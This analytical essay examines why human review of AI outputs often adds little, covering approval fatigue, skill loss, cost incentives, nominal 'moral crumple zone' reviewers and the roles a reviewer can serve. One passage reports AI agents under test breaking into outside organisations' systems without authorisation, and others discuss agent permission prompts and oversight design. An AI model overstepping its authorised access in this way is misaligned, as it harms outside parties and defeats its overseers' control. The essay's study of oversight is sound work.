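In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which supports the idea that attention depends on what the AI system shows. But the radiologists in the X-ray study spent about 4% longer on a case when they had AI help. Their experiment was short, however, so they had not seen months of correct outputs that could make checking seem pointless.

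An economic model by Susan Athey and colleagues explains why the problem may grow as AI improves. *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (Stanford HAI, 2020) describes the model, which examines how an organisation should divide authority between a person and an AI system. An organisation may do better to leave a person in charge even if the AI system would decide better, because people work harder to gather information when their decision counts. In some versions of the model, improving the AI system harms the firm because the loss of human effort outweighs the gain in software quality. If the AI system decides and people correct it, the arrangement works best when the system fails often enough to keep them alert. The model also allows for an "antagonistic" AI, whose outputs conflict with what employees want, so that they have to make an effort to get their way.

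In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations, explains that when employees see that careful review will rarely catch an error, motivating them to inspect becomes expensive. For example, suppose checking a case takes effort the reviewer values at $1, she catches every error in the cases she checks, and her employer can reward only the errors she finds. If the AI system is wrong in one case in five, she needs a reward of at least $5 per error to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong in one case in a hundred, she needs at least $100. As errors become rarer, the reward eventually exceeds what the error would have cost the employer.

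These models leave out professional pride and fear of blame for a disaster, both of which can keep people careful without a bonus. But better training won't remove the difficulty the models describe, because reviewers who cut corners have understood the error rate correctly.

An organisation can look for review times that shorten as the AI system improves, or for approvals that come before anyone could have opened the file. Speed alone is ambiguous, since an experienced reviewer may know where to look. Planting known errors among the cases is a clearer test of whether reviewers are checking the work.

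### Skill loss

A reviewer's effort can stop falling the day a manager starts paying attention to it. Lost skill takes longer to restore, and the reviewer may not know she has lost it.

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists whose clinics had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

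Critics point out that the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search. They add that neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become less skilled. Margondai and colleagues treat the result as a first, contested sign of lost skill. They also note that reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' problem-solving skills, so a new tool does not always weaken the abilities it replaces.

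A more established comparison comes from aviation, where pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their manual skills but get worse at knowing what the aircraft is doing, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. A reviewer needs these same three abilities when an AI system goes wrong.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a user's behalf, erodes the abilities that oversight requires. An agent can generate plans, actions and messages faster than anyone can read them, and repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking at what they approve. Experienced programmers come to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. They add that developers often train AI systems on human feedback,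 so careless approvals could also make later systems worse.

The paper is a position statement and reports no new experiment. Its account of approval fatigue is convincing, because the volume of material alone makes careful review unrealistic. The case for lasting skill loss is weaker. It draws partly on a study that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Margondai and colleagues consider that study suggestive at most, since it had 54 participants and has drawn published criticism of its methods.

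To detect skill loss, an organisation has to test reviewers without the AI system from time to time, using cases of constant difficulty. It also needs a comparison group with less exposure to AI. Otherwise it may mistake a change in patients or staff for a loss of skill, as critics say happened with the colonoscopies.

### How one reviewer can do both

The same reviewer can accept too many of an AI system's outputs and also override too many, because the two faults can arise on different cases. Suppose the system marks 900 of 1,000 outputs as confident and gets 882 of them right, and marks the other 100 as uncertain and gets 70 right. The reviewer glances at the confident outputs and approves them all, so she misses 18 errors. She studies the uncertain ones carefully and substitutes her own judgement, which is right only 60 times. The process with her review gets 942 outputs right, while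 the system alone would have got 952.

The reviewer accepted too many of the AI's confident outputs, which she didn't check, and overrode too many of the uncertain ones she did check. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found both tendencies in the same experiment, where people gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when those predictions were confident. A general instruction to be more sceptical might make this reviewer check the confident outputs, but it would also encourage her to overrule the uncertain ones. Counting her overrides would not reveal the problem, because the total could look reasonable.

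People can also make a better system worse by double counting evidence. A radiologist who generally gives the AI system too little weight can still rely on it too much when it repeats something she has already seen. She needs to judge what its output adds to what she knows, and she can't do that by applying the same level of trust to every output.

### Remedies that narrow the gap

One popular remedy is to have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the AI system's. *From Tool to Teammate* tested this with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to give its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's and comment on both. One group answered first with their usual reference sources and scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The other group could use the AI from the start and scored 85%.

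Both workflows helped, but the trial provides little evidence that the separate first opinion was the reason. The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be chance, and the group with the AI from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Asking the doctor first also didn't produce two independent opinions. The researchers had told GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but its answers followed hers anyway. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it wasn't given a doctor's answers. An organisation that wants separate opinions should therefore withhold the reviewer's answer from the AI system until the system has produced its own.

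GPT-4 alone scored 90% according to the trial's summary and 87% according to its detailed results. The doctors in both workflows came close to GPT-4's score but did not exceed it. The differences were not significant, but the researchers estimated GPT-4's score from only 30 answers, so the trial does not establish that the doctors matched it.

Outcome feedback, which tells reviewers after each case what the right answer was, may do more. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions with such feedback. People working with AI scored below the better of the two working alone when they had no feedback (*g* = −0.17) and above it when they did (*g* = +0.12), although neither figure was clearly different from zero.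 Explanations of the AI's output seemed to help only when combined with feedback. The estimate was +0.30 with both, though the interval again included zero, and −0.31 with explanations alone, a clear loss.

The pattern makes sense, since a reviewer cannot learn when to trust an explanation if she never finds out whether it was right. But no study in the set randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Feedback could help a person working with an AI system outperform the system alone, but nobody has yet shown that it does. The feedback also has to arrive soon enough to learn from. A baggage screener can open the bag to check, while a loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays.

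Kong and colleagues simulated people who gave the AI the right amount of trust. Accuracy rose by about 2.6 points for people working with GPT-4o, still short of GPT-4o's score alone, and hardly rose for those working with the weaker model.

There is less evidence for the remedies that address effort and skill. Cachon recommends making inspection quicker and easier, which would reduce the effort that discourages people from doing it. Mitchell and colleagues propose pauses at important decisions, rotation of reviewers, training in the signs of fatigue, and ways to preserve reviewers' skills, such as practice without the AI system. These remedies are sensible given the mechanisms, but their effect on a review process with a highly accurate AI system has not been measured.

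### Remedies that can exceed the AI system

To beat the AI system, the process has to use something the reviewer knows and the system does not. One way is to send her only the cases where she is likely to have such information. In the example of 1,000 cases, she would no longer see the 900 confident outputs, which she was approving without checking them properly. If she could also read files that the AI system could not, and got 80 of the uncertain cases right instead of 60, the process would score 962, ten more than the AI system alone. Without those files, sending her the uncertain cases would still lower the score, so the AI system's uncertainty is not a sufficient reason for review.

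Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division of their X-ray cases, taking account of the radiologists' time. It gave most cases to either the AI system alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who saw the AI system's prediction. An earlier version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy for fact-checking was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases rather than from showing people the prediction. If an organisation gives each group of cases to either people or the AI, depending on which does better on that group, the results will be at least as good as full automation, leaving aside the time people spend and provided the organisation's estimates hold for new cases.

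In statistical pooling, a person gives a probability for every case without seeing the AI system's output, and a formula weighs the two. In the X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI system ranked a patient with an abnormality above one without 85% of the time. A pooled formula did so 88% of the time and outperformed 86% of the radiologists. The researchers fitted the formula to the same cases they scored it on, so the true gain may be slightly smaller. Berger and colleagues describe synergy as well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically, in contrast to experiments where people combine them themselves.

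Pooling works because it avoids the errors that the radiologists made. The formula can give the AI system its proper weight and allow for the overlap, and it applies the same weights every time. But the reviewer can only influence the result, not override it, which would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to leave the decision with a person. Reviewers who know how the formula works might also exaggerate their estimates to get the outcome they want, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues leave for later research.

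Developers could also build AI systems that use evidence the reviewer doesn't. Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the X-ray study, told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers might train for "the best possible AI tool for humans" instead of the best AI tool overall. Kong and colleagues show that reducing the overlap between what the AI system and the reviewer know can raise the pair's accuracy even if the system itself gets no better. A larger system won't necessarily reduce the overlap. In their model, if it draws more evidence at random from the same pool, the share that the person already knows stays the same on average. The drawback of this approach is that a system that is worse alone would make a poor replacement if the reviewer were absent or careless.

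### Whether poor design explains the results

Reviewers may do badly because researchers and software designers put them in a bad position, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on outcomes. They also cite an argument that some experiments withhold information that even an ideal decision-maker would need. A poor result in such an experiment is weak evidence of what an experienced reviewer could do.

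Better design can also produce gains where there were none. The earlier trial of ordinary GPT-4 found no significant benefit for diagnosis, while *From Tool to Teammate* used the same cases and scoring with a redesigned version and found a clear one. Part of the improvement may have come from the doctors' greater experience with AI, since 32% of doctors in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in the later one.

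The X-ray study is harder to dismiss. Its participants were professionals doing familiar work, and they received training on the AI system, saw fifty examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. They still gave the AI system about a quarter of the weight they should have, and offering some of them money for accuracy made no significant difference. However, 48% of them did improve on average with AI help, and the study did not test how many more would learn to do so with months of feedback.

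So the objection is right that poor results don't prove people have nothing to add. The pooled formula beat the AI system only because the radiologists' judgements contained information that the system's predictions did not. But in the designs with the best evidence of beating the AI system, people no longer approve every output. They either decide some cases themselves or give an opinion that goes into a formula. These designs offer little support for the usual requirement that a person see each output and accept or replace it.

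Design can also help less as AI improves, because no interface can help a reviewer contribute information that the system already has. The radiologists' extra information was worth three points of ranking accuracy when the AI system could use only the X-ray. If a later system could also read the clinical history, much of that advantage might disappear.

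## Working out the incentive to remove the person

An organisation that is free to drop its reviewer will usually compare what she costs with what she adds. Dropping her saves her wages and lets decisions go out sooner. It may also let the organisation take on cases that it had to turn away because she had no time for them. If her review lowers accuracy, the organisation avoids errors too. Over a month, the gain from dropping her is

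*N*(*wt* + *d*) + *Lm* + *hN*[*fp* − *c*(1 − *p*)].

*N* is the number of cases, *w* the reviewer's hourly cost, *t* the hours she spends on each case and *d* the organisation's cost from delay per case. *L* is the number of cases lost because review cannot keep up, *m* the profit on each of those cases and *h* the average cost of an error to the organisation. The square bracket comes from the break-even rule. It is the share of outputs she spoils minus the share she corrects, so it is negative when she improves the results. If the organisation replaces her with something else, such as a second AI system that checks the first, the total falls by the cost of the replacement.

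The hypothetical insurer's reviewer costs €36 an hour and spends ten minutes on each claim, which comes to €6 a claim, or €60,000 a month for 10,000 claims. When the AI system is right on 94% of claims, she adds a net 196 errors a month, so removing her saves money and improves accuracy. If the system were right on only 80%, she would prevent a net 280 errors a month, at about €214 each. The insurer would still gain by removing her if the average error cost it less than that.

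This calculation includes only the cost of an error to the insurer, which can be much lower than the cost to the claimant. A wrongly refused claim may ruin a family, but the insurer keeps the money unless somebody appeals or sues. An organisation can therefore have a financial reason to remove a reviewer who still improves the results.

Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every claim. The reviewer can click "approve" in ten seconds, which costs €0.10. At that speed she overrides nothing, so accuracy stays at the AI system's level.

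| Arrangement | Review cost per claim | Review cost per month | Wrong decisions per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute review | €6.00 | €60,000 | 796 |
| Ten-second approval | €0.10 | €1,000 | 600 |
| No reviewer | €0 | €0 | 600 |

If the insurer keeps the review in name only, it saves €59,000 of the €60,000 it would save by breaking the rule openly, and it gets the full gain in accuracy. One person could approve the month's claims in about 28 hours. By the insurer's figures, having a reviewer spend ten minutes on each claim is the most expensive and least accurate option.

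In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. A manager who sets a daily quota of claims can reduce review to a formality without telling anyone to stop checking.

### When review holds up the work

The insurer has a steady number of claims. In software development, the amount of code to review has grown because AI systems now write much of it, and at some companies human review has become the slowest step.

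*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before the company merges it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

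The company closed most of this gap by handing review to software. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers commented fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. Silent approval does not prove that a review was nominal, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to add. But the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while her silent approvals doubled, as one would expect if she had run out of time.

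Delays persisted where people stayed involved. After allowing for the author, month and size of the change, He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The rougher measures of quality showed no sign of harm from the shift to automation. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss many defects and outages, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that quality suffered. Still, a manager who looked only at these figures would see no reason to hire more reviewers. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may move more slowly.

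Less detailed figures from elsewhere fit the same pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 1,255 teams, in which heavy users of AI merged 98% more pull requests but review time rose by 91%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before, and 13% felt it less often. Similarly, 47% said their reviews were more often less thorough than they wanted, and 19% said this happened less often. One developer said that colleagues in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review."

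Developers who used AI to review code did not seem to find it easier to keep up, perhaps because the busiest reviewers are the ones who use it. Organisations disagree about what to do. Newman and colleagues report that the software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and the Debian operating system project require human review of every pull request.

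### What people do when they can switch review off

Coding agents provide a more direct test, because users can often decide how much to approve. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. In an earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent proceed without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom.

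Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate could reflect good judgement. To find out, Anthropic paid for an experiment in which a research vendor showed each of 1,053 testers one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

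In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It reports that business users who adopted it submit about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic sells the product, and keen users may have been more productive anyway, so auto mode may not have caused the whole gain. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Even so, these users gave up a safeguard that mainly protected their own work, with no competitor or regulator involved. An organisation that reviews claims for someone else's benefit has less reason to keep its safeguard.

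Users paid more attention to larger questions, and rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. A rule that requires a few important decisions from a reviewer may therefore meet less resistance than one that requires hundreds of small ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Whether review cancels the saving

Police forces are adopting AI to save officers' time. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that general-purpose AI saves time only to the extent that people relax their review. General-purpose AI means systems built on large language models, which can attempt any task a user describes in words. An older, purpose-built system gives an officer a risk score, and she adds what she knows about the case without repeating the calculation. A language model that summarises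 the evidence produces the analysis she would have written herself. To find an error in it, she has to know the right analysis already or work it out, so the software saves her little time.

The paper is a preprint that argues this point without measuring it. The claim holds when the officer needs nearly as long to check the output as to do the task herself. If a model summarises a three-hour witness interview and leaves out the one remark that contradicts the suspect's alibi, nothing in the summary reveals the gap. She would have to go through the interview to find it, which would take up most of the time saved. But if the summary gives the wrong date for the interview, she can check that in seconds. Tests can also expose some faults in computer code without anyone reading every line.

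So the claim is too strong for general-purpose AI as a whole, though it describes an important class of tasks well. A police force could also keep most of the saving by having officers thoroughly check a random tenth of the summaries and use the rest unchecked, rather than review every summary less carefully. This would show how often the model makes mistakes. Relins and Birks would still be right that officers had relaxed their review, because nine in ten summaries would inform decisions without being checked.

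### The argument from competition

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole economies. They worry mainly that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need people to take part. Three of their supporting claims bear on human-in-the-loop requirements. Firms that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that hand authority to AI systems. Firms and workers will invest less in human skills because they expect automation. And the more value is lost by restricting AI, the stronger the incentive will be to get round the restriction.

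The claim about competition is sound if review costs enough to affect prices and rivals can avoid that cost. A six-euro review adds far more, proportionally, to the cost of a claim for a cracked phone screen than to one for a burnt-down house. If customers choose an insurer mainly by price, phone insurers will therefore come under pressure much sooner than home insurers. Kulveit and colleagues offer no data on firms that lost business because they kept strict oversight. The software company that He and colleagues studied doesn't provide that evidence either, because the pressure there came from an executive's target and the study did not follow the company's rivals.

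A legal requirement also reduces competitive pressure, because if every insurer in a country has to spend €6 a claim, none of them falls behind the others by complying. Competitive pressure is therefore a stronger argument against relying on voluntary oversight than against a rule. The pressure returns where foreign firms escape the rule, or where a domestic rival complies in form but doesn't properly review claims. An insurer that does review them properly then competes with one that spends €0.10 a claim, and it may stop doing so even if its managers would prefer not to. Kulveit and colleagues recognise the international problem and say that such measures will depend on coordination between countries.

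Training can decline before any reviewer leaves. A young claims assessor who expects software to do the job in five years has little reason to spend three of them learning it, and her employer has little reason to pay for the course. Poorly trained reviewers then miss more errors and make more mistaken overrides, which raises the gain from dropping them, so the expectation of automation helps to bring it about. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of developers agreed that reviewing now felt less like an opportunity to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. This suggests that training suffers when AI writes the code, but it does not show that anyone cut training because they expected automation. A human-in-the-loop requirement that people believed would last could give employers a reason to keep training, but only if it demanded meaningful review rather than a ten-second approval that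 takes no skill.

The more an organisation gives up by following a rule, the more it is tempted to evade it. The insurer's temptation grows as the AI system improves, because removing the person still saves €59,000 but avoids more errors. Whether the insurer acts on it depends on other things, including the chance of detection and the penalties, and some managers obey rules even when doing so costs them money. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI influence "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps", which fits a rule that imposes the full cost of review on every case. Reviewing fewer cases would weaken the motive for evasion, so whether their conclusion holds depends partly on how the rule works.

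### Keeping a person for the blame or the brochure

Some organisations have a reason to keep a reviewer even though they don't want her to review anything. If the AI system wrongly refuses a claim for urgent surgery, the insurer can blame the employee who approved the refusal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the employee's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even though she had little control over it, which protects the technology and the people responsible for it.

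This protection is limited because, in many legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work. Blaming the reviewer may therefore protect the managers' reputations more than the insurer's money. It is also unfair to the reviewer. Her name is in the log beside the decision, even though she may have had ten seconds for the claim and no realistic way to refuse. If she realises this, she may override more often to protect herself, which would make the insurer's decisions less accurate, or she may want more pay for taking the risk.

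A nominal reviewer can also reassure people who would otherwise object to the software. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply the title term to language that makes an AI system look safer by mentioning a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. They compare it with greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. The phrase "human in the loop" reassures because most readers assume a person who is present can catch mistakes.

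The law can reward the same vagueness. Wilson and colleagues point out that a proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role, which gave companies an incentive to claim that one did. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, reserves some rights for people subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing". Britain's data protection regulator says human input must be meaningful, so a token reviewer should not be enough to remove these rights. But a claimant who receives a letter with an employee's name on it may never learn that the employee spent ten seconds on the case. Wilson and colleagues also quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

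Wanting to save money and wanting someone to blame both lead to nominal review. For €1,000 a month, the insurer keeps the AI system's accuracy and nearly all of the saving, and it gets a person to name in its brochure and in its defence. Removing the person completely would save only a little more and leave the insurer with no one to name in either place.

### What keeps real reviewers without a rule

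Liability raises what an error costs the organisation, which can make a careful reviewer worth her wages. But if she adds more errors than she prevents, higher liability is another reason to drop her, unless she is especially good at catching the expensive ones. A court might also find the organisation negligent for having no human reviewer, regardless of the accuracy figures, which would give the insurer a reason to keep her.

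Legal concerns can also lead a company to keep a check but automate it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company where engineers hated approving an agent's every action, but skipping approval seemed too dangerous for security and legal reasons. One engineer began building a tool to send sensitive actions to a person, then dropped the project when Anthropic released its automated check. He now uses that check for all the code he writes, but still reviews the agent's work himself when it affects other teams. This is one story that a vendor chose to publish, but it shows a person staying involved where colleagues would bear the consequences of a mistake.

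Some customers may prefer a human decision and pay extra for it, as they might for a conversation with a doctor. This can support real review if customers can tell whether they received it. A patient who talks to her doctor for twenty minutes knows she has had the doctor's attention. An insurance customer can't see how long anyone spent on her claim, so an insurer that advertises "human review" can charge her for a ten-minute review that took ten seconds. Honest competitors then have trouble proving that their service is better. Customers' preferences therefore protect people who deal with customers directly more reliably than they protect reviewers in a back office.

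Reviewers are in a stronger position when they know something the AI system doesn't, as the radiologists with access to patients' clinical histories did. Developers told Newman and colleagues that AI systems often missed knowledge that only the team had, or the local conventions of a very large or old program. In the survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards broader questions, such as a change's design and purpose. An organisation that benefits from this knowledge will want to keep the people who have it, at least until someone writes it down in a form the software can use.

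The review may also teach the reviewer something she needs for the rest of her job. One developer called code review his main way of understanding what was happening in the product, so he was reluctant to let his review agent run without him. This understanding could help months later, when the product fails and somebody has to know how it works, but the accuracy of the reviewed changes doesn't measure it. In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that review had become less useful for this purpose and 38% disagreed, so the benefit may be lost if reviewers have to hurry.

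Distrust after a failure can bring people back even where they add no information. If the insurer's software wrongly refused hundreds of flood claims, customers might insist that a person decide the next ones, and the insurer might agree so as not to lose them. Managers also have reason to be cautious about dismissing reviewers, because a single disaster afterwards would be much easier to trace to the managers than the ordinary errors the reviewers used to cause. But customers apply this pressure only after the harm, and each month without a failure makes it harder to justify spending €60,000 on review. An anxious insurer can also just put an employee's name on every letter, at €0.10 each.

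## Deciding what the person is there for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn policymakers against adding a person to an automated decision without specifying her role. Unless the role is stated, nobody can check whether she has the powers it requires or whether the rule has achieved anything. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator notices that software handles unusual cases worse than people do, so he adds a person and expects the strengths of both. He may instead get the weaknesses of both, such as a slow reviewer whose prejudices undo the software's consistency.

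The warning is more persuasive because its authors disagree about the technology. Price expects medical AI to do much good and doubts that doctors will often improve it, while Crootof has argued that autonomous weapons are bound to make terrible mistakes.

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the person. She may correct the output when the software makes a factual error, misses something about the particular case or reproduces a bias. She may provide resilience by taking over or stopping the system in an emergency. She may give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or be accountable for it. She may slow the system down, as traders would if they had to approve every automated trade, or connect it to its users, like a tax adviser who enters a client's details. She may be there to keep her job, which they call a "warm body" role. Or she may stand in as proof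 that somebody did something about the risk. They suspect that many reviewers now play this last role, sometimes alongside others.

These roles require different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the output, while one who explains decisions has to understand how the software reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. If a rule requires only "human review", the organisation has to guess which powers to give the reviewer.

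Correcting ordinary errors stops being a reason for review once the reviewer causes more harm than she prevents, and an organisation can measure when that happens. For each of the other reasons, a drafter should ask whether it still holds if the AI system does the task better, what form of involvement it calls for, what burdens that imposes and on whom, and whether something less burdensome would work. Two of the nine roles are easy to rule out. A timer can slow a system down without the expense of paying a person to do it, and few legislators would openly defend a reviewer whose only job is to look like a safeguard.

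### Catching rare failures

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who had to respond, thought a real attack unlikely, partly because there were only five missiles, and he did not approve retaliation. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* tells the story but warns against drawing business conclusions from one case. Nobody knows how often such systems correctly raised no alarm, and better engineering might have kept this alarm from reaching Petrov. He also had knowledge from outside the system, and few people have had a stronger motive to get a decision right.

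This reason for keeping a person still holds, because an AI system that beats people on average can fail badly in a situation its developers never tested. An AI agent can also fail by doing its task well through means that nobody authorised. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations, which neither company had authorised them to attack.

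A reviewer who checks only the finished work could easily miss this kind of failure, because the work may be excellent. She needs records that the agent cannot edit, showing which accounts and machines it is using, and a way to cut it off. This puts her on the loop most of the time. The agent should have to wait for her approval only before the few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a hospital's records.

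*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues for human control without appealing to moral or political values. Someone who relies on a better-informed AI system should still look out for evidence that it is mistaken or working outside its domain. The paper therefore proposes checkpoints at which people reconsider whether to keep relying on the system. This is a good argument as long as people can recognise such evidence. If software becomes better than people at recognising the limits of its own competence, the same argument will be a reason to have software do the checks.

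Watching a system takes less work than approving everything it does, but it can still cause problems. If a nurse stops a hospital's dosing software because of a false alarm, patients have to wait while the staff work out doses by hand. A less disruptive precaution is to limit what the system can access. An agent without access to the payroll cannot change anyone's salary, however badly it behaves. Automated checks may also do better than people at routine monitoring, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. But a check built on a similar model may miss the same problems as the agent, so it still makes sense to have a person investigate alarms and look for failures that the designers did not imagine. The argument for this is weakened by the lack of evidence that people catch such failures, beyond a few famous stories.

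### Someone to answer for the decision

Even an accurate system harms some people, and they can reasonably expect someone to explain what happened and put it right. Better software makes these cases rarer, but the people it still harms deserve the same response.

Putting someone in the loop does not automatically meet this expectation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires a link from the system's behaviour to a person who understood and could influence it. Crootof and colleagues similarly accept that a reviewer may be responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A doctor who weighs a software recommendation alongside other considerations may meet this standard. An employee in Elish's "moral crumple zone" does not, because she is blamed for a result she had little control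 over.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer USS *John McCain*, which collided with another ship in August 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, not knowing that this mode removed safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the mistake. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. The captain had authority over the ship but lacked information that the system's designers and buyers could have given him, and punishing only him did little to make them more careful.

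For routine decisions, the best person to hold responsible is usually someone over the loop, such as a senior manager who approves the system for use, sees its errors and the complaints about it, and can suspend it. She needs to look at an individual case only if somebody complains. The organisation pays for her time and perhaps for the risk she takes, but her role does not make the decisions less accurate. Requiring a reviewer for every case costs much more, and it directs blame away from the people who could have prevented most of the errors.

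The law could also make the organisation pay for any harm its system causes, whether or not an employee was careless. This is cheaper than review, and the victim does not have to find a guilty person. However, a claimant who is paid still does not learn why the system refused her, and a rich company may choose to pay rather than fix the fault. Liability can therefore provide compensation, but someone still has to explain the decision and correct the system.

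### The claim to be judged by a human being

A defendant facing prison may object to being sentenced by software, however accurate it is. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) supports this kind of objection on grounds of dignity and argues that people should make the final decision, or at least review it, when someone's life chances or liberty are at stake.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, the reviewer matters simply because she is human. Software that decides from a person's data treats him as an object, and only another human can show him the respect he is owed. In the weak version, she matters because of what she does for him, such as listening to his side, allowing for circumstances missing from the data, or giving reasons he can dispute.

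Better software cannot refute the strong version, but this also makes it hard to assess, because no evidence about how well software treats people could count against it. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, calls this view of automated decisions "neo-Luddite". Even people who accept it should object to nominal review, since a stranger who clicks "approve" without reading the file shows the defendant no respect. The strong version therefore requires a person who really decides every case, which is the form of involvement that costs the most in wages and leads to the most errors.

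The weak version is easier to accept, but better software is more likely to undermine it. An AI system might one day listen to a claimant and explain a decision more patiently than an overworked official does. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives a reason why people would still have a role. It distinguishes safety, which means avoiding certain harms, from legitimacy, which depends on proper procedures and on whether those affected can challenge a decision. Software could classify every benefit claim correctly under an unfair rule, and claimants would still need someone with the authority to change the rule. This is a convincing argument for human control over rules and serious disputes, but a much weaker one for human review of every routine decision under an undisputed rule.

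Some organisations may care more about whether people accept their decisions. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more to them whether someone had collected the data for that particular decision or a third party had compiled it. An agency that wants public acceptance might therefore gain more from collecting its own data than from adding a reviewer.

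With this reason, unlike most others, the person who bears the drawbacks of a human decision can also be the one who benefits. One claimant may want a human decision even if it is more likely to be wrong, while another may prefer the software. If the decision affects only the claimant, the agency can let each of them choose, which costs less than having a person review every case. Choice works less well when the decision affects other people too. A prisoner seeking parole may choose between a person and the software based on which is easier to persuade, and the public would bear the risk.

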